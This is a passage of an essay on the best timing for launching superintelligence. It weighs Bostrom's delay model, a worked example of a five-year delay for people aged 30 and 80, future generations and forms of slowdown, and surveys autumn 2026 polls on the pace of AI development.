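| Risk today | If it halves every year | Every 5 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait 1.6 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 2.2 years | Launch now |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 8.8 years | Wait 5.9 years |

If safety improves very quickly, a short wait removes most of the danger. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little while people keep dying of other causes. The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate and the starting risk is high.

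More detailed versions of Bostrom's model change the timing but seldom favour very long waits. The best wait is longer if people care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

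Bostrom's formula overstates deaths during the first few years of waiting by a factor of about three. He assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, to get an average of 40 remaining years. The real rate is about 0.8% by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die much later. With the real rate, the best wait for a 10% risk that halves every five years is about five years instead of zero.

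In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper to support acceleration and ignore its caveats. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is one part of a plausible moral view, and not the view he would endorse overall. The 97% figure is therefore not the risk he considers acceptable.

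### A five-year delay at 30 and at 80

Suppose that launching AI now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting five years would cut the risk to 5%. Suppose also that a successful launch would add so many healthy years that what matters most is living to see it. If d is a person's chance of dying from other causes during the wait, the delay is better for them when

(1 − d) × 0.95 > 0.90

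so d must be below 5.3%. The death rates in the table are rounded assumptions, roughly right for the United States.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying from other causes within five years | 1% | 30% |
| Chance of surviving a launch now | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of living to see a launch in five years and surviving it | 94% | 66.5% |
| Halving the risk is worth a five-year wait if today's risk is above | 2% | 46% |

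The 30-year-old should want the delay even if it reduced the risk only to 9%. Removing the risk entirely wouldn't make the delay worthwhile for the 80-year-old, who would have only a 70% chance of living to see the launch. For Americans, the preference would switch at around age 60.

The result for the 80-year-old depends on AI extending life. If they have nine years left and a successful launch would add less than about three years, they should want the delay too. The 30-year-old should want the delay however many years AI might add.

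These calculations are selfish. Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people should accept bigger risks than would be good for humanity. Someone who is both old and powerful has the strongest selfish reason to speed up AI development.

For the 8.2 billion people alive today, a five-year delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% would leave slightly more survivors on average than a launch now. A launch now would leave an average of 7.38 billion. During the delay, about 310 million people would die at the current rate, and 95% of the remaining 7.89 billion is 7.50 billion. The delay would therefore leave about 120 million more people alive on average, even if a successful launch now would have prevented all 310 million deaths. If the delay cut the risk only to 8%, it would leave about 120 million fewer people alive than a launch now.

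### Future generations

The case for waiting is much stronger if future people count. If humanity could otherwise expect to last another 100,000 years, a five-year delay would use up at most one part in 20,000 of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 0.005 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view.

Jones counts future generations but gives less weight to those who live later. Giving them more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% in the middle row. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

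That 91% depends on people having to launch AI now or never. If they can wait and launch a safer system later, future generations still get the longer lives, and rushing gains those generations almost nothing. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk stops falling may be best. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model, then found in 2025 that a coding error had affected the results. In the corrected version, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

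### What kind of slowdown

None of these models shows that a campaign for a five-year delay would succeed, or that the delay would halve the risk. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. AI development might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military projects. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. A government might also make a temporary ban permanent.

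If a 30-year-old hopes that AI will give them centuries of life, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can cancel the benefit of waiting. In the example, they have a 94% chance of living to see a successful launch after the pause and a 90% chance if the launch happens now, so a roughly 4% chance of a permanent pause would cancel the advantage. Someone who doesn't expect AI to lengthen their life would lose much less from a permanent pause.

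Whether to support a slowdown depends on what the proposal would do. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind is a short pause by the leading company just before it uses its most powerful system, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Leads are now only a few months, so such a pause might add little safety. An international ban could last longer, but it would need strict enforcement. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence. Someone who wants five more years of safety research might reasonably oppose a permanent ban.

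### What the public said in autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about the speed of AI development soon after Hubinger's warning and a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to moderate the pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the wording of several US polls, including those in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public First polled people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico.

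| Poll in September 2026 | Sample | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | What US AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | Stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
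| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | More than 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | Pause 45–51%, continue 31–40% |

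In surveys taken about a week apart, 55% of respondents to the CBS News poll and 77% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted companies to stop or slow down AI development. Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of the difference. Its question described a stop or slowdown that would last only until someone had checked the systems for safety, which is easier to support than one with no stated purpose or end.

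This caution predates the warnings of September 2026. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

Public First also asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Averaged across the six countries, 12% of people said it almost certainly will, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. In each country, between 55% and 65% either gave that answer or called the risk "significant" or "moderate". The poll didn't attach percentages to these words, so we can't tell from the answers how large a risk people would accept.

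Fear of extinction and support for a pause don't match closely. The Blaze reports that 63% of the 2,064 Americans in the poll saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% wanted a pause. Voters on the left and right were equally likely (17%) to say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, yet 58% of those on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% on the right. Voters on the left were more likely to see a significant risk (26% against 17%), which may explain part of the gap.

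Competition with other countries may explain more of it. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States shouldn't fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several of the countries, most people were willing to fall behind if that made AI safer. Two people who see the same danger can therefore disagree about a pause because one expects a foreign rival to ignore it.

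Some of the 17% may not have meant "almost certainly" literally, and may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they were alarmed. In the CBS News poll that same week, only 12% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing AI, although stopping is the obvious choice for anyone nearly sure that AI will kill everyone. The two polls had different samples, so this is only weak evidence.

People can also want slower AI development for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a 58-year-old truck driver says his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten of those polled thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Support for slower development is therefore weak evidence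 that someone has a high p(doom).

In the same poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people aged 60 or over. This fits the delay example, but few people have probably compared their own death rate with the risk from AI. Many older people who do make that comparison will also care about grandchildren, who have far more years to lose.
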